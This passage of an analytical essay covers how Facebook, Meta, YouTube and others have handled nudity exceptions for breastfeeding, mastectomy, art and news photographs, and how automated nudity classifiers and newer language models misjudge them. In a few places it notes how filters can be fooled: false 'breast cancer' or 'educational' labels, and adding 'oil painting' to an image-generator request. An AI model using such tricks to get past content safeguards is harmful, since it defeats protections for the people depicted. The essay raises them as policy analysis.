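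The first four rows follow much the same pattern. Facebook removes a picture, the poster's complaint attracts public attention, and the company says it made an error. It then writes an exception that covers roughly what the complaint was about, and before long someone posts a similar photograph that the exception doesn't quite cover.

Some of the removals described as errors in these disputes were mistakes under Facebook's own rules. Techlicious judged that neither of two photographs by a mother named Kemp broke the areola limit, and reported activists' complaints that Facebook routinely removed pictures like hers. In December 2011 Facebook apologised to a woman in North Carolina for removing her breastfeeding photograph, which it called an accident. Kwasnica complained the following month that the company kept removing nursing pictures and blocking accounts, "usually 'in error'". In other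 cases the reviewer had applied the rule correctly, and the rule was the problem. In 2014 the spokesperson told the Daily Dot, whose article Salon republished, that Facebook had "always allowed" breastfeeding photographs and had removed some mistakenly, but also that it would now allow an exposed second breast. If allowing those pictures required a new rule, then reviewers who had removed them earlier were following the old one.

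The difference matters because it changes the remedy. Better training might have prevented the removal of photographs like Kemp's, but not of a picture of a one-sided mastectomy. Myers West observed that Facebook tended to stress continuity over change when it discussed its policies. Calling a removal an error fits that habit, since it lets a company restore a photograph without admitting that anything was wrong with the rule.

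Techdirt concludes that these disputes will go on "basically forever" because no set of rules can cover every case. That's true, but the disputes over nursing now affect fewer people. In 2008 Facebook's rule could catch any nursing mother whose areola showed, while the later cases involve a supplementer and a goat. Facebook has done worse on breast cancer, since awareness campaigns were still disappearing seven years after the 2014 change. According to Malfacini, however, Facebook made the childbirth exception without a petition, after its own reviewers noticed the posts.

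### The 2019 advertisements

In May 2019 Breast Cancer Network Australia and the bakery chain Bakers Delight launched their annual fundraising campaign with pictures of ten topless breast cancer survivors holding cupcakes to their chests. Facebook rejected the advertisements. According to Techdirt, Facebook said they sold a product and didn't teach anything about the disease or show women how to examine their breasts. It said it held advertisements to a higher standard because people can't block them the way they can block posts from a page they follow.

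Four years earlier, Facebook had promised always to allow photographs of mastectomy scars, and at least some of these pictures showed such scars. The promise evidently didn't cover paid posts. The charity called the decision "nonsensical".

Facebook's second reason has some merit, because someone who follows a cancer charity has some idea of what to expect, while people see advertisements without choosing to. The demand for education is harder to defend. Under it, survivors must justify showing their bodies by teaching someone something, which the rule for ordinary posts didn't require of a mastectomy photograph. Facebook presented the higher standard as deliberate, so the explanation that its advertising rules merely hadn't caught up with the rules for posts is a little generous.

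YouTube allowed breastfeeding videos containing nudity before it let creators earn advertising money from them, Marketing-Interactive reported. After that change, YouTube still restricted advertising on educational videos with no "contextual reference to breastfeeding, such as a child about to breastfeed", so a lesson that showed a bare breast but no baby could stay online but earn less.

### What Meta allows now

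Meta's current policy still removes most images that show female nipples. Its rules for medical cases differ in who may see the image and whether a label appears first.

| Treatment | Images |
|---|---|
| Visible to everyone, no label | Female nipples in breastfeeding; squeezing of the breast while breastfeeding |
| Visible to everyone behind a label | Female nipples "in a medical or health context (including mastectomy or cancer survivor tattoos)"; genitals in a medical context, such as birth or self-examination |
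| Adults only, behind a label | Female nipples or genitals "in the context of gender confirmation surgery"; drawings or other digital images of explicit sexual activity in a medical context |
| Removed | Realistic images of explicit sexual activity, even in a medical context |

The rule used to allow mastectomy pictures, like breastfeeding pictures, without a label. The revision that changed "uncovered" nipples to "visible" ones added a label requirement for mastectomy pictures. This weakens the promise always to allow such photographs, because they stay up but viewers have to click through a warning to see them.

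If a nipple is visible, Meta shows photographs of a chest after cancer surgery to everyone behind a label, but shows similar photographs after gender-affirming surgery only to adults. If the patient doesn't say why they had surgery, the reviewer has to guess.

### Exceptions by purpose

YouTube's *Nudity & Sexual Content Policy* bans nudity "meant for sexual gratification", but it may allow sexual content whose primary purpose is educational, documentary, scientific or artistic (EDSA), provided it isn't gratuitous. *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (Naidu, 2025) reports that YouTube added public interest content, such as parliamentary proceedings, to these exceptions in December 2025.

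Under this rule, the same shot of a breast can be acceptable in one video and forbidden in another. In YouTube's example, a documentary on breast cancer may show nude breasts, but nobody may cut out those shots and post them for sexual gratification. A nipple rule with a health exception would be hard to apply to the clip, because it still shows a patient in a medical setting. YouTube's *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content* also lists a video of a medical professional conducting a physical examination as a case where nudity can have scientific value.

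A rule about purpose avoids some of Facebook's stranger questions. Reviewers don't have to decide whether a child can walk, and the girl with the goat would probably have been allowed in a documentary about drought. But the uploader loses certainty. Reviewers first check whether a video breaks a rule and then decide case by case whether it deserves an exception, and YouTube warns that adding context doesn't guarantee one. Breastfeeding or childbirth shown "out of context" may not qualify. A creator therefore can't rely on YouTube's published category the way a nursing mother could rely on Facebook's "always allow", at least when reviewers followed it.

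Reviewers also have to infer purpose from what they can see or read, and YouTube tells uploaders to put context in the title and description. To choose between removing a video and restricting it to adults, YouTube considers whether breasts are the focal point, how the subject poses, and whether the nudity is fleeting or prolonged. These are proxies too, though reviewers can weigh several together. A lesson on how a baby should latch on has to keep a breast in the middle of the picture for several minutes, so its focal point and duration count against it even though its purpose is innocent.

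Anyone can add written context, whether or not it's true. TikTok's 2021 guidelines had a purpose exception worded almost identically to YouTube's. *#SEGGSED*, an online study of sex education on TikTok, describes creators who labelled their videos "For Educational Purposes Only", and one who displayed a screenshot of the guidelines at the top of many of her videos to try to prevent their removal. TikTok still took down educators' videos, and the educators cited the exception in their complaints. If a company believed every such label, pornographers could use it too, but ignoring all of them would in effect remove the exception. The company behind an image generator would face the same choice when a user types "for a nursing course".

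Pinterest used to exempt specific subjects from its nudity rules, as Meta does. Its guidelines said that "content about breastfeeding and mastectomies is also allowed", and they accepted nudity in paintings, sculptures, science and history. According to *Pinterest bans all nudity in the US* (Schneider, 2025), Pinterest deleted the whole passage from its American English rules in June 2025 and began treating all nudity like pornography. The British, French, German and Spanish versions still had the exceptions when Schneider wrote.

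## Exceptions for art and news photographs

Facebook allowed painted and sculpted nudes for years before it put that in writing. In 2011 it blocked the New York Academy of Art's account over Steven Assael's drawing of a woman's naked torso. The company then admitted a mistake and said it had an "unwritten policy" of allowing drawings and sculptures of nudes, as Harris recounted in *Facebook now likes nudity—but only in art* (2015). The academy couldn't have looked that policy up, and the reviewer may not have known about it either.

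Drawings are easier to allow than photographs because Meta's concerns about consent and age matter less for them. A life drawing usually shows a model who agreed to pose, or nobody in particular.

In March 2015 Facebook published the policy in new standards that allowed "photographs of paintings, sculptures and other art that depicts nude figures". Two executives wrote that the standards "themselves are not changing", which fits what the company had said in 2011.

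People who posted art kept losing their accounts despite the exception. AP's *What Facebook's policy on nudity means in practice*, from February 2016, mentions the critic Jerry Saltz, who posted graphic images from medieval art, and a New York gallery that posted an image of an artist sitting topless on a toilet. The medieval art plainly qualified for the exception, though the gallery's image did not if it was a photograph. Apollo's *Why Facebook’s art censorship has landed it in court* points to one likely reason: users could still report art, and reviewers could still remove it as "sexually suggestive".

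### The lawsuit over Courbet's painting

Gustave Courbet's 1866 painting *L'Origine du monde* shows a naked woman's torso and genitals at close range. Frédéric Durand-Baïssas, a schoolteacher in Paris, posted a photograph of it on 27 February 2011. Facebook deactivated his account within hours, according to *L'Origine du monde et le devenir de l'art sur un réseau social*, a note on the case by the law firm CMS. He sued Facebook that October.

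Facebook's first defence concerned jurisdiction rather than art. Its terms required users to bring disputes in Santa Clara County, California, and it argued that a free service doesn't create a consumer contract. A pre-trial judge in Paris rejected this in March 2015, and the appeal court agreed on 12 February 2016. In *Clause abusive (Facebook)* (2016), the Cour d'appel de Paris explained that Facebook profited from advertising and paid apps even though users paid nothing, and that Durand-Baïssas had not used his account for business. Suing in California would have cost him far more than the contract was worth, while Facebook could easily defend itself in France. The court held the clause unfair and disregarded it.

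Establishing which country's courts could hear the case took more than four years. On 15 March 2018, a Paris civil court found Facebook at fault for closing the account without notice or reasons, but dismissed all of Durand-Baïssas's demands, including €20,000 in damages, as Stapley-Brown reported in *French court makes mixed ruling in Courbet ‘censorship’ case* (2018). He had opened a new account and posted the painting there the day Facebook closed the old one, and he couldn't show that he had lost his contacts.

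The court also held that Durand-Baïssas hadn't proved the painting was why Facebook closed his account, though it very probably was. His lawyer argued that the timing couldn't be a coincidence, and a Danish artist, Frode Steinicke, said that Facebook had removed the same painting from his account that year. Facebook offered no other explanation and spoke only of "a simple contractual dispute", according to AFP's *Facebook denies 'censoring' 19th-century vagina painting* (2018). Its failure to give reasons put it in breach of contract but left Durand-Baïssas without the evidence he needed. As CMS pointed out, the court never directly decided whether a social network may censor a work of art.

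He was preparing an appeal when the two sides settled in 2019, with Facebook agreeing to donate an undisclosed sum to Le MUR, a French street art association. Hyperallergic's *Facebook Settles 8-Year Case With Teacher* describes him as having won in 2015, after which Facebook clarified its nudity rules. But he won only the argument about jurisdiction that year, which supported French users' right to sue Facebook in France. Facebook issued the new rules in the same month as the ruling but declined to say whether the two were connected, and the new rules also covered breastfeeding and mastectomy.

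### The napalm photograph

Facebook relented much faster in September 2016, when a newspaper editor and a prime minister were among those complaining. The picture was *The Terror of War*, which shows nine-year-old Phan Thi Kim Phuc running naked down a road in 1972 after a napalm attack on her village. The photograph had long been credited to Nick Ut, but World Press Photo suspended that attribution in May 2025 because the evidence about who took it was inconclusive (*Authorship attribution suspended for ‘The Terror of War’*).

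Tom Egeland, a Norwegian author, posted the photograph. Facebook removed it, then temporarily banned him after he criticised the removal. When the newspaper Aftenposten posted it in response, Facebook asked the paper "to either remove or pixelize" it, according to DW. Aftenposten's editor, Espen Egil Hansen, protested in an open letter to Zuckerberg. Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, posted the photograph too, and Facebook removed her copy. She reposted it with a black rectangle over part of it, KQED reported.

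Facebook at first defended the removals, saying it was hard to allow a photograph of a naked child in one instance and not in others. It reversed itself the next day. Justin Osofsky, who ran its community operations, called the removal a "mistake".

Facebook's trainers had used the "Napalm Girl" photograph as an example of what to remove, two former employees told Reuters (Toh, *Facebook Execs Feel the Heat of the Platform's Biggest Content Controversies*, 2016). The trainers taught that the photograph broke the rules despite its historical significance, because it showed a naked child, in distress, photographed without her consent. The reviewers who removed it were applying the rule as Facebook had taught it, much like those who removed photographs of one-sided mastectomies before 2014.

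Facebook said it restored the picture because of its "status as an iconic image of historical importance" (Fortune, 2016). That reason covers only photographs that are already famous. A picture taken last week of an unknown child in the same condition has no such status, although it might do more to change the course of an ongoing war.

Six weeks later the company promised a broader exception. In *Input From Community and Partners On Our Community Standards*, Kaplan and Osofsky (2016) said it would allow more posts that people find "newsworthy, significant, or important to the public interest", even if they would break the rules. They also admitted that newsworthiness is "highly subjective". In *Our approach to newsworthy content*, Meta traces its current newsworthiness allowance to this promise and to the criticism over the photograph. Meta seldom grants the allowance, and documented only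 44 cases in the year to June 2025.

Meta's later exception for nudity in pictures of famine and war crimes covers only adults. Kim Phuc was nine when she was photographed, so the picture that started the dispute still depends on Meta's newsworthiness allowance.

Art that the art exception doesn't cover is sometimes allowed because of what the accompanying post says. A Brazilian politician posted a clip from the film *Xica da Silva* that showed bare female nipples, in a post accusing the government of neglecting the country's cinema. Meta allowed the post because it discussed the film's artistic value and contained political criticism. A film student who posted the same clip just to praise the photography would have had a much weaker case.

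### Museums and artists

Museums still had trouble after 2015, even though much of what they show is painting and sculpture. In early 2018, news outlets reported that Facebook had censored the Venus of Willendorf, a figurine about 30,000 years old in Vienna's Natural History Museum, as pornographic. Stapley-Brown blamed the company's algorithms, and Facebook apologised. The stone figurine is clearly a sculpture, so this was a wrongful removal rather than a gap in the rule. The following year Instagram took down a 1910 nude by Natalia Goncharova that the Palazzo Strozzi in Florence had posted, then reversed the decision.

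Advertisements caused separate disputes. In 2018 the tourist board of Flanders complained that Facebook was rejecting advertisements that showed Rubens's nudes. The board made a video in which guards at Rubens's house in Antwerp steered anyone with a social media account away from the nudes. That August Facebook rejected an advertisement from the Montreal Museum of Fine Arts because it included nudes by Picasso.

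The rule itself was stricter for advertisements, as in the case of the breast cancer survivors with cupcakes. The advertising rules that Meta published in 2024 gave a nude statue as an example of what was permitted and "artistic implied nudity", which shows less, as an example of what was forbidden.

In October 2021 Vienna's tourist board gave up on persuading the large platforms to allow nudes from the city's museums and opened an account on OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for pornography, to show them. This was a good publicity stunt. OnlyFans permits nudity, so the board could post Egon Schiele's nudes without having to prove that they were art.

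Photographers complained that the exception had never included them. In June 2019 the photographer Spencer Tunick and the National Coalition Against Censorship, an American free speech group, gathered more than a hundred naked people outside Facebook's New York office. The participants covered themselves with pictures of male nipples, which Facebook allows. The company agreed to discuss its treatment of photographic art with artists and curators.

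Meta's nudity rule still has no exception for art photographs. In these disputes, Meta has conceded less than one would think from the headlines. It restored works that the rule already permitted, apologised for some of the removals and agreed to a discussion.

### "Real world art" and "digital imagery"

Facebook's internal slides, which the Guardian published in May 2017, distinguished art made by hand from art made on a computer. Drawing, painting and sculpture counted as "handmade" or "real world" art and could show both nudity and sexual activity. Photography and video didn't count as handmade. The slides also allowed naked children in handmade art.

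Facebook had previously banned nudity and sexual activity in digital art. According to Hyperallergic's *Leaked Document Lays Out Facebook’s Policy on Sex and Nudity in Art*, the company explained in a slide that it had wanted to remove "a lot of very sexual digital nudity" but was catching more and more digital art that wasn't sexual. The 2017 update therefore allowed digital nudes but still banned digital sex. Facebook also admitted that reviewers struggled to tell handmade and digital pictures apart. It gave them examples in which paper was clearly present or the image showed a real object, often an ancient sculpture.

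Digital artists have since lost what they gained. In mid-2022, Meta's public list of forbidden nudity still covered only "imagery of real nude adults". A later version, in force before May 2025, added "digital imagery". The policy now bars "photorealistic/digital imagery" of nudity, and Meta says this includes AI-generated pictures whether or not they look like photographs. The spread of image generators in those years is the most likely reason for the change.

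Meta has also tightened its rule for paintings. In May 2025 it began limiting real-world art to adults, behind a warning label, if the art shows genitals, an anus, close-up buttocks or female nipples and "the nudity is the focus of the image". A Last Judgement with many small nude figures could presumably stay open to everyone. In 2018 Facebook's head of public affairs in France said *L'Origine du monde* absolutely had a place on the site. Under the new rule it can stay there, but only for adults who click through a warning.

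Meta's rules on sex in art are harder to follow. Facebook once removed a post by the art magazine Hyperallergic that showed a 19th-century Japanese print of a woman and an octopus having sex. One line of the current policy bans real-world art depicting fetishes that involve bestiality. Another lets adults see bestiality in real-world art if the figures aren't real and the person posting it does so neutrally or to condemn it. To apply both lines to the print, a reviewer has to decide whether it depicts a fetish.

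Four works illustrate the main distinction. Suppose each depicts much the same reclining woman, with her nipples visible, and no medical, protest or other exception applies.

| Work | Result under Meta's rule | What could upset the result |
|---|---|---|
| An oil nude, filmed in its frame during a gallery visit | Adults only, behind a label | The nude may be too small in the shot to be its focus |
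| A photograph of the same painting, cropped to the canvas | Adults only, behind a label | A reviewer may take it for a digital picture |
| A fine-art nude photograph | Removed | The poster may photograph a framed print on a wall |
| An AI-generated nude in the style of an oil painting | Removed | A reviewer may take it for a photograph of a canvas |

Users can upload only a picture of an oil painting, so Meta has to judge what was in front of the camera. A cropped photograph contains much less evidence of that than a video filmed in a gallery, because cropping out the frame and the wall to show the painting better also removes the signs that it is a painting.

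A fine-art nude photograph doesn't qualify for Meta's art exception, however good it is. This holds even if it hangs in the same museum as an oil painting that does qualify, and even if the model signed a release, which is better evidence of consent than most paintings offer. The outcome is less certain if a visitor photographs the framed print, because the print is a physical work of art and Meta describes real-world art as "photographs of paintings, sculptures, etc". The 2017 slides left photography out, and the current public policy doesn't define the "etc".

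Photographs of lifelike sculptures can be mistaken for photographs of naked people. In November 2018 Facebook permanently disabled the account of Ruben Cordova, an art historian, after he posted a picture of *Self-Portrait with Sculpture* by John De Andrea, who makes such sculptures. The exception covered the work, but a reviewer could not have told that by looking at the picture for a few seconds.

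Meta bans the AI picture but permits the cropped photograph, even though the two may look almost identical. The ban is also easy to get around. The person who generated the picture can pay someone to copy it in oils, then post a photograph of the copy, and the image counts as real-world art.

### When a generator can imitate any medium

The distinction made more sense when imitation was difficult. A reviewer in 2017 could look for paper, brushwork or a plinth, and passing off pornography as a painting usually took painting skill. An image generator can now add paper grain, cracked varnish, a gilt frame and a gallery wall on request. Reviewers will therefore let AI nudes through if they trust those signs and remove real paintings if they don't.

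Better detection of AI-generated pictures would help with part of this. Some AI companies attach a hidden record of origin to the pictures their models generate, and a platform that reads the record can apply its ban without judging from the picture itself how it was made. But taking a screenshot usually removes the record, and a missing record doesn't prove that a person painted the picture.

Even perfect detection would leave a problem, because the medium was only a proxy. Handmade art was a reasonable sign that nobody had been secretly photographed, and it took enough work to limit the number of pictures. Neither holds for generated pictures. A generator can put a classmate's face on an oil-style nude in seconds, so a painterly style no longer suggests that the subject is imaginary or agreed to pose. It can just as easily produce a Rubens-like woman who never existed and whom publication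 can't harm.

Judging by medium alone, Meta would remove the image of that imaginary woman but let adults see an amateur's nude painting of a real neighbour, based on the neighbour's holiday photographs. Meta's separate rules on sexual exploitation might protect the neighbour, but the art exception wouldn't.

Those separate rules contain a more promising test. Under the 2017 slides, reviewers had to remove a painting and a sculpture of the rape of the Sabine women, probably because they show sexual violence. Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* now makes a conditional exception for "real-world art depicting non-real people". The exception still requires real-world art, but it also depends on whether the person in the picture exists, which is much closer to what the rule is meant to protect. However, reviewers usually can't tell from the picture whether the person exists. They would recognise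 a film star in an oil-style nude, but not somebody's classmate.

Meta's cruder solution of banning nude AI images whatever they look like is defensible. If reviewers can't tell which generated images show real women, removing them all protects those women, and some of the images lost took almost no effort to make. But the ban also covers a nude that someone spent a week drawing by hand on a tablet, which is work Facebook had deliberately decided to allow in 2017.

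A company that runs an image generator can't copy the exception for physical art, because everything its model produces is digital and the exception would permit nothing. If the company instead exempted images that look like physical art, a user could get any nude, including one of a real person, by adding "oil painting" to the request.

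## What automated nudity detection gets wrong

Moderation software has to detect nudity in a photograph and decide whether an exception applies. It has been fairly good at detecting nudity for years. Deciding on exceptions is harder because, unlike detecting nudity, it may require understanding the caption, words printed on the picture, or the user's reason for posting it.

### The breast cancer symptoms case

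In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image for Pink October, an international breast cancer awareness campaign. It had a Portuguese title about the signs of the disease and eight photographs of symptoms, with labels such as "ripples" and "wounds". Five showed uncovered female nipples. In the other three, the nipples were out of shot or behind a hand. According to the Oversight Board's January 2021 decision on the case, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, a nudity classifier found and removed the post with no human involved.

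The classifier correctly detected nipples, but Facebook's rules already allowed them for breast cancer awareness. The user appealed, and the post stayed down. Facebook had said publicly that the pandemic had reduced its review capacity and that a person wouldn't see every appeal. It learned of the mistake only when the Board took the case, and it restored the post in early December, after the user had lost the whole campaign month.

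Facebook then asked the Board to drop the case as moot, since both sides now agreed that the post should stay up. The Board refused. It read its charter as requiring a disagreement only when the user runs out of appeals to Facebook. Otherwise Facebook could escape a ruling on any case by restoring the post first. Facebook also argued that the Board should consider the outcome, not whether software or a person produced it. That's a weak argument, because a reviewer who misjudges a picture makes one mistake, while a classifier is likely to repeat the mistake on every similar picture.

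The Board thought the software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese. Meta denied this in its *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* (2023). It said its models did take text on images into account, but had few breast cancer posts to learn from because such posts were much rarer than forbidden nudity. People also wrote "breast cancer" on forbidden pictures to confuse the system, so Meta couldn't simply train it to allow any image with the phrase. A model that recognises the words but has learned to give them little weight will still remove the post, as would a model that can't read them.

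The Board asked Meta to improve its detection of text on images, tell users when software had made the decision, and let them appeal automated removals to a person. It also asked Meta to regularly audit a representative sample of automated removals and to publish figures on how many automated removals reviewers later reversed. Meta agreed to work on detection. It said it was still assessing the notices, the figures and the human appeals, and it later declined to adopt the proposal on appeals.

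Nobody outside the company could say how many similar posts Instagram had wrongly removed. In *InternetLab’s comment on Oversight Board case 2020-004-IG-UA*, Monteiro, Martins and colleagues used Instagram's own reports to estimate that about 100,000 wrongly removed pieces of content had probably stayed down. Instagram restored 108,300 pieces removed for nudity in the first quarter of 2020, but only 3,300 and 3,200 in the next two quarters, when users couldn't appeal. The estimate assumes that Instagram kept removing pictures at much the same rate and with the same accuracy, which may not be true of those months. But the drop is so large that most of it must come from the missing appeals, so a low number of restored posts doesn't show that the software is accurate.

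### One repair for one disease

In July 2021, Meta introduced improvements to Instagram's detection of text that suggests a breast cancer context. In the 30 days from 25 February 2023, it sent human reviewers an additional 2,500 pieces of content that the software would previously have removed, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025).

Pictures with the words "breast cancer" now go to human review instead of passing automatically. This was a good solution to the evasion problem, because a pornographer who adds the words gains little. The 2,500 reviews presumably included some pornography with a false label, so they can't all be counted as rescued awareness posts.

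The fix also covered only breast cancer. In November 2023, Meta restored two educational posts about ovulation, one on Facebook and one on Instagram, after the Oversight Board asked about them (*Educational posts about ovulation*, 2023). In March 2025, a Facebook user in Poland complained about the removal of a picture of someone examining himself for testicular cancer. The complaint went to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms under EU law. Meta's rules had an exception for such pictures, and the centre recommended restoring this one behind a warning screen, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). Either reviewers or software could have made these later mistakes, but a system that looks for breast cancer terms wouldn't have prevented them.

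### Three classifiers on artistic nudes

Platforms keep their classifiers secret, so outside researchers test public ones that probably work similarly. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested NudeNet, OpenNSFW2 (the model Yahoo uses) and Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble. They ran each on contemporary artworks that platforms had removed, on nudes from the online collection WikiArt, and on pornography from Reddit. The removed artworks came from Don't Delete Art, a group that campaigns against such removals.

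| Share of pictures classified as unsafe | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 removed artworks | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| 3,173 WikiArt nudes | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| 3,043 pornographic pictures | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

Private Detector flagged the least art, but only because it flags less nudity in general. It missed more than a quarter of the pornography. NudeNet and OpenNSFW2 caught almost the same share of pornography, but OpenNSFW2 flagged more than four times as many WikiArt nudes. A platform using OpenNSFW2 could therefore have flagged far fewer paintings by switching to NudeNet, while still catching about as much pornography.

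After the researchers retrained all three classifiers on WikiArt nudes and pornography, each classified more than 95% of similar pictures correctly but passed only about 60% of the removed artworks. Private Detector had passed 78.5% of those artworks before retraining and passed 57.9% afterward.

Some of those works would have been difficult for anyone to classify. The researchers counted all art as safe, but two thirds of the removed works were photographs or photorealistic drawings, and Meta's exception covers only physical art such as painting and sculpture. Instagram had removed more of them than any other named platform, but it may have been following its own rule in many cases. The WikiArt results are a better guide to what Meta itself would call a mistake.

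The researchers had more success with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. They compared each picture with phrases such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Porn" and classified it by the closest matches. CLIP passed 84.7% of the removed artworks and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes, but it missed about 17% of the pornography, against 4% for NudeNet. Riccio and colleagues credit the improvement on art to combining images with text, which is a little misleading. CLIP was given the same few phrases for every picture and never a work's own title or caption, so the only information specific to each picture was visual. The experiment is good evidence that CLIP is a better image model, but it doesn't measure how much a caption would help.

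### Scores for women and men

NudeNet flagged 8.3% of the female nudes on WikiArt and 5.5% of the male ones, and Private Detector had a gap of about the same size. OpenNSFW2 flagged slightly more men than women. All three classifiers agreed on 81 works as unsafe, and 75 of these showed a female body, partly because the collection has four times as many female nudes as male ones. Eleven of the 81 were by Zinaida Serebriakova and three were by Amedeo Modigliani, although the collection has 53 works by her and 54 by him. Serebriakova painted far more naturalistic bodies, which probably explains the difference.

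Commercial classifiers also score how "racy", or sexually suggestive, a picture is, and journalists found much larger differences in these scores. For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft's tool gave a picture of two women in underwear a raciness score of 96% and a picture of two men in underwear 14%.

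In their best test, one of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, posed in long trousers with a bare chest, and Microsoft's tool scored the photo below 22% for suggestiveness. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra and was 99% when the bra was held next to him. Only the bra had changed, and wearing it covered more of his chest, so the classifier had apparently learned to treat a bra as a sign of sexual content.

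The tools did no better with a medical image. The journalists tried a US National Cancer Institute photograph demonstrating a clinical breast examination. Google's tool gave it the highest possible raciness score, Microsoft's rated it explicitly sexual with 82% confidence, and Amazon's labelled it explicit nudity. The photograph is close to the picture the nursing student wanted from ChatGPT, and AI companies also use classifiers alongside their generators.

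Amazon replied that its service only returns labels and "does not determine the appropriateness" of a picture. That is a reasonable defence of a tool that detects nudity. A platform makes a mistake when it deletes every labelled picture without checking whether an exception applies. Microsoft's score is harder to defend, because calling the examination sexual is false.

The journalists picked the photographs themselves, so their results don't give an error rate. Microsoft said its own initial check hadn't found more false positives for women. The journalists also posted the two underwear pictures on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. The picture of the women got eight views in an hour and the picture of the men got 655, but two posts can't establish that the raciness score caused the difference.

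### A hypothetical context check

A platform might hesitate to add a check for exceptions because most of its removals can be correct without one. As an invented example, suppose a nudity classifier flags 100,000 images, and 3,000 of them are permitted because they show breastfeeding, surgery or a painting. If the platform removes every flagged image, 97% of its removals are correct, even though it has wrongly removed all 3,000 permitted images.

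Now suppose the platform adds a context check that recognises 80% of the permitted images and wrongly clears 1% of the forbidden ones.

| | Permitted images | Forbidden images |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 97,000 |
| Cleared by the check | 2,400 | 970 |
| Removed | 600 | 96,030 |

The check cuts wrongful removals from 3,000 to 600, but it also lets through 970 forbidden images, which make up 29% of everything it clears. It catches 99% of forbidden images, but the ones it misses make up such a large share because forbidden images outnumber permitted ones by about 32 to one. If even a few of the 970 are non-consensual, a cautious platform may prefer the 3,000 wrongful removals.

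The platform could also pay people to review the 3,370 cleared images before deciding. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 28 hours, compared with 833 hours for all 100,000. But 600 permitted images would still be wrongly removed. Loosening the check to recognise 95% of permitted images and clear 5% of forbidden ones would reduce that number to 150, if the reviewers made no mistakes. They would then have 7,700 images to review, which would take about 64 hours.

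### Automated moderation in 2025 and 2026

The EU's Digital Services Act now requires Meta to publish some of the data that the Board requested in 2021. In the first half of 2025, Instagram removed 1,702,347 posts in the EU under its policy on nudity and sexual activity, and software made 92% of those removals, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025). Users made 364,143 complaints about such removals, and Instagram restored 215,448 posts, or about 59 for every 100 complaints. For hateful conduct, it restored about 16 posts for every 100 complaints.

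These ratios are rough because some of the complaints and restorations concern removals from earlier periods. Meta also notes that some restored posts had not been removed in error and that some errors are never reversed. People are also more likely to complain when they have a good case. Still, the restored posts equal almost 13% of nudity removals in the period, and many people whose permitted pictures were removed presumably never complained.

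Appeals Centre Europe, which is outside the platforms, found something similar. Between January and August 2025, it overturned 57% of the nudity decisions in which it could see the content. That figure covers several platforms and excludes cases the Centre decided for the user by default because the platform never sent the post. In several nudity disputes, users said that an exception for art or medical awareness should have applied. Here too, the error rate across all removals must be far lower.

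Instagram also reduced the distribution of 1,849,505 posts in the EU for nudity or sexual activity, all of them automatically. Meta says such a demotion doesn't mean a post broke any rule. Users complained 489 times, and Instagram lifted 258 demotions. With so few complaints, most users probably didn't notice, so complaints are almost useless for finding errors here.

Meta announced its move to language models in March 2026, alongside a plan to rely less on outside moderation companies, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta says the new systems understand more context, but its published successes in this area concern sexual solicitation and nudity that older systems had missed. Those results don't show whether the new systems can recognise a mastectomy photo or a Rubens painting.

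The best public test of such models uses posts from Bluesky, a smaller social network that publishes its moderation labels. Bluesky labels pornography and nudity with a commercial classifier, Hive. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compares human labels for 4,000 posts with those from Bluesky's system and from several models that read a post's images and text together. Given only a short description of each label, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions to the instructions roughly halved the share they flagged and brought their labels closer to the human ones.

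In 2021, Meta's classifier had to learn the breast cancer exception from examples, and there weren't enough of them. A language model can now apply an exception as soon as somebody writes it down, even if it concerns an uncommon disease.

But the models weren't better than Bluesky's system in every way. On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 caught 67% of the violations, and 55% of the posts it flagged were violations. Bluesky's system caught only 12% but flagged no post wrongly. These percentages cover harassment and violence as well as nudity, and only about 27 of the posts were violations, so a few different judgements would change the results a lot. A user posting a permitted photograph might still have been safer with Bluesky's older system. Neither the models nor Bluesky's system flagged any of the 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities.

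Majumdar and colleagues also asked the models to cite the rules behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had labelled. Google's Gemma 4 received 177 rules and never cited half of them. Some of those rules may not have been relevant to any post, but others may have been exceptions the model failed to apply. Most tests couldn't distinguish irrelevant rules from missed exceptions. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) points out that moderation benchmarks usually check only whether the final label is correct, not whether the model applied the right rule or should have deferred for lack of context.

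### Whether errors fell

By the second quarter of 2025, Meta had cut its enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% since January, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). A platform can make fewer mistakes just by removing less. The Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar found that Meta reduced content moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025, as *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* reports. If a company removes 74% fewer posts and gets the same share wrong, its mistakes also fall by 74%. The two figures cover different regions, so the EU reduction doesn't explain the American one, but the fall in American mistakes is not in itself evidence of better software.

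The share of removals that are correct is a better measure. It rose on Instagram between late 2025 and mid-2026, which suggests that the error rate there has fallen. But the figure covers every policy, and permitted nudes are a small part of it, so Meta could have raised it without recognising any more breastfeeding photographs or painted nudes.

### Technical limits and company choices

In 2020 Meta had a reasonable technical excuse for mistakenly removing breast cancer posts. Its classifier had few examples of them, and having a person review every flagged picture would have been very expensive. Both problems are less serious now.

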